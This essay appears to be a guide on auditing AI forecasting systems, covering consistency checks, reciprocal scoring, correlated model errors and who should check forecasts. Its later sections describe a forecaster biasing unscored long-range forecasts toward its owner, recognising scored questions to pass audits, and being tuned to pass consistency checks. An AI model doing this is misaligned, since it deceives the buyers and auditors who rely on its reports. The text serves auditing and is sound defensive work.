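| Systems tested | Threshold for each | Questions for an 80% chance of confirming an edge of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
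| 1 | 5% | 350 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 660 |
| 173 | 0.03% | 1,030 |
| 527 | 0.01% | 1,180 |

Picking ten finalists on one set of questions and then testing only those ten on new questions takes less effort. The correction Dominus applied to ForecastBench's 527 entries is less strict than Bonferroni's because it allows a small share of false findings. That is reasonable for making a shortlist, but a buyer who will rely on a single system should want the stricter test.

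Neither correction helps if many questions depend on one event. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win an election, and 100 events each have an 80% chance of happening if the first party wins and a 20% chance if the second wins. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes the first party will win says 80% every time, and can expect to score 0.16 if that party wins and 0.52 if it loses. If ten systems gamble on each party, the ten that picked the winner will probably rank above every honest system. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. They recommend testing over several separate periods, since a gambler is unlikely to guess every key event correctly.

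### Catching contradictions

Nobody can score a forecast about 2035 today, but an auditor can check whether a system's forecasts contradict each other. Suppose an AI gives these probabilities about a treaty:

| Check | Forecasts | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | Treaty by 2035: 50%. No treaty by 2035: 60% | They should add up to 100% |
| Nested dates | Treaty by 2030: 12%. Treaty by 2035: 9% | The later deadline can't be less likely |
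| Linked events | Opposition wins: 40%. Treaty if it wins: 50%. Both: 30% | Both should be 40% × 50% = 20% |

Someone who could trade against the AI at its own probabilities would make a guaranteed profit. In the first row, the trader would sell it both contracts for a total of $1.10 and later pay out $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses guaranteed profits like this to measure how serious a contradiction is. On its scale, forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation barely count as a failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also 10 points off, but they score more than five times as badly because an error of the same size counts for more near certainty.

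OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading reasoning model when it was tested, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites. These checks test whether the probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to about 100%. The model also failed 56% of the checks that used two differently worded versions of the same question. Newer models may do much better. Market prices have fewer contradictions, probably because traders can profit from removing them. Fan and colleagues grouped Polymarket contracts on the same geopolitical event with different deadlines. A contract with a later deadline should cost at least as much as one with an earlier deadline, because it allows more time for the event to happen. The later one was more than 2 cents cheaper in only 0.6% of their daily snapshots.

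But consistent forecasts can still be wrong, as Polymarket's prices often were just before unscheduled events in geopolitical conflicts. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance always passes the negation check. An AI that assigns 20% to a treaty and 80% to no treaty also passes, but if the treaty's real chance is 50%, its forecast is 30 points too low.

Some checks predict accuracy better than others. Across the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, failures on the linked-events check correlated at 0.92 with Brier scores on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The sample of models was small, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so these figures don't show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate.

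Researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to related questions to make them more consistent with each other. The adjusted answers did better on the consistency checks used to make the adjustments, but neither their accuracy nor their results on other checks reliably improved. A company could make similar adjustments to pass an audit. The auditor should therefore keep the checks secret, ask each question in a separate session, and treat a failure as much stronger evidence than a pass.

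### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another way to judge forecasts about the distant future is to compare them with other people's. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

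Unfortunately, other strategies can also be stable. Suppose three people get a prize if they agree on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all research the question and say 500 million, all say 100 million after a quick web search, or all say zero. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that the low-effort answers stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one person will do the research.

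In a test of the method, 1,284 people forecast ten outcomes about three weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. On the main measure, people given a reciprocal score were about as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group with no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which covered their whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the outcome-scored group.

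Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this experiment differed from the method's basic design because participants had to predict the answers of superforecasters, who were scored on real outcomes. It therefore didn't test what happens when nobody's score depends on the truth. Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods of this general kind and concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend them for practical use yet.

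Peer-based scores have one advantage, because a single outcome is a noisy measure of skill. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 50% will still score better than the correct forecast three times in ten. A good crowd's average may be close to 70%, so comparing forecasters with it can identify skill sooner. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* found this in a study of 894 people. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used peer-based scores to give better forecasters more weight, which improved combined forecasts across 14 sets of human data.

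That advantage disappears when the forecaster knows more than its peers. Suppose an AI finds overlooked documents that justify a 70% chance of a coup, while a human panel without them says 20%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the panel's median, the honest forecast gets a penalty of 0.25 and repeating the panel's view gets none, so an AI trained on such scores would learn to predict human opinion.

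Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters may hold back private information, and suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a document, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But if each has a one-in-1,000 chance, because finding it means reading thousands of court files, they will all miss it 95% of the time. Filling the team with copies of the same AI would remove disagreement without making the forecast more accurate.

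### Bias on the questions nobody scores

A system could also bias only the forecasts that nobody can check. Suppose a company's forecaster answers 1,000 short-term questions well, but on 20 questions about the effects of AI regulation in the 2040s, it shifts every forecast by 15 points in the company's favour. The bias would not affect its record for well over a decade. The company might have arranged this, or training might have produced it by accident. Public benchmarks would not reveal the bias because they rank systems only on questions that have resolved.

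An auditor can look for the same bias on similar short-term questions. Suppose a high forecast would suit the company on 200 such questions, the system's forecasts average 56%, and half of the events happen. The 6-point difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suspicious but not conclusive. The same difference would reach two standard errors with about 280 questions, and a 15-point difference would reach it with about 45.

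The auditor can also test whether the system's forecasts favor the company that owns it. The auditor asks the system to predict the consequences of a rule that would cost the company money and, in a separate session, those of a nearly identical rule that would cost a rival the same amount. If the system repeatedly predicts worse consequences from the rules that hurt its owner, the company should have to explain why.

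A system that can recognise scored questions could still pass both tests. Lehmann notes that scoring rules still reward honesty when the scorer checks only a random share of the answers. An auditor could ask 200 questions that are expensive to settle, such as whether a job-training scheme raised wages, and pick 20 at random to investigate after the forecasts are in, so that the system can't adjust its answers to the ones that will be scored. But if the system was biased on only 20 of the 200, the sample will contain about two of them, so the auditor should sample more heavily from the subjects where bias would do the most harm.

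Asking a second AI helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of two systems has a 5% chance of a serious error on a question. If the errors are independent, both systems will be wrong 0.25% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong 2.6% of the time, and the second system will miss about half of the first one's errors.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that such correlations are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more when models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Using a model from a different developer may not reduce the correlation much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other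 models' answers and found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

No one seems to have measured how often the leading AI forecasters make the same errors, though it would be easy to do with published forecasts. Until someone does, agreement between two systems is only weak reassurance, though disagreement is a good reason to investigate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that shared errors can be consistent with one another, so consistency checks can miss them.

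### Choosing who checks

No single checker covers everything, and most of them become less useful once AI forecasts better than any human.

| Checker | What it can catch | What it misses once AI is better than every human |
|---|---|---|
| Rival AI models | Careless errors, and bias that favours one owner | Mistakes that the models share |
| Human panels | Misread questions, bad sources and missing facts | Whether a disagreement comes from the AI's insight or its bias |
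| Prediction markets | Errors that traders can profit from correcting | Errors on distant questions with little trading, or where the AI's own trades set the price |
| Public benchmarks | Poor accuracy on questions that resolve | Bias on questions that don't |
| Auditors with access | Deleted forecasts, discarded versions, and differences between the tested system and the one on sale | Bias that leaves no sign they would recognise |

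Public benchmarks are the most reliable check, because they score forecasts against actual outcomes, so the judge doesn't have to be smarter than the AI. They are probably enough for a company that wants forecasts of next quarter's sales. A government that relies on forecasts about the 2040s also needs an auditor with access to the system's logs and a rival model from another developer. The auditor should be able to rerun the exact version on sale, and the system's developer shouldn't be able to dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome result.

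A human panel can still help by turning a disagreement about the distant future into questions that resolve soon. Suppose an AI gives a war by 2040 a 70% chance and the panel gives it 40%. The auditor asks both sides which events in the next six months would fit their view, and finds ten separate events to which the AI gives 80% and the panel 50%. If the AI's probabilities are right, the ten results will typically favour its view over the panel's by about seven to one. The results would show whether the AI or the panel better understands what is happening now, but they wouldn't prove the 2040 forecast, because a system with a hidden bias could be honest about all ten events.
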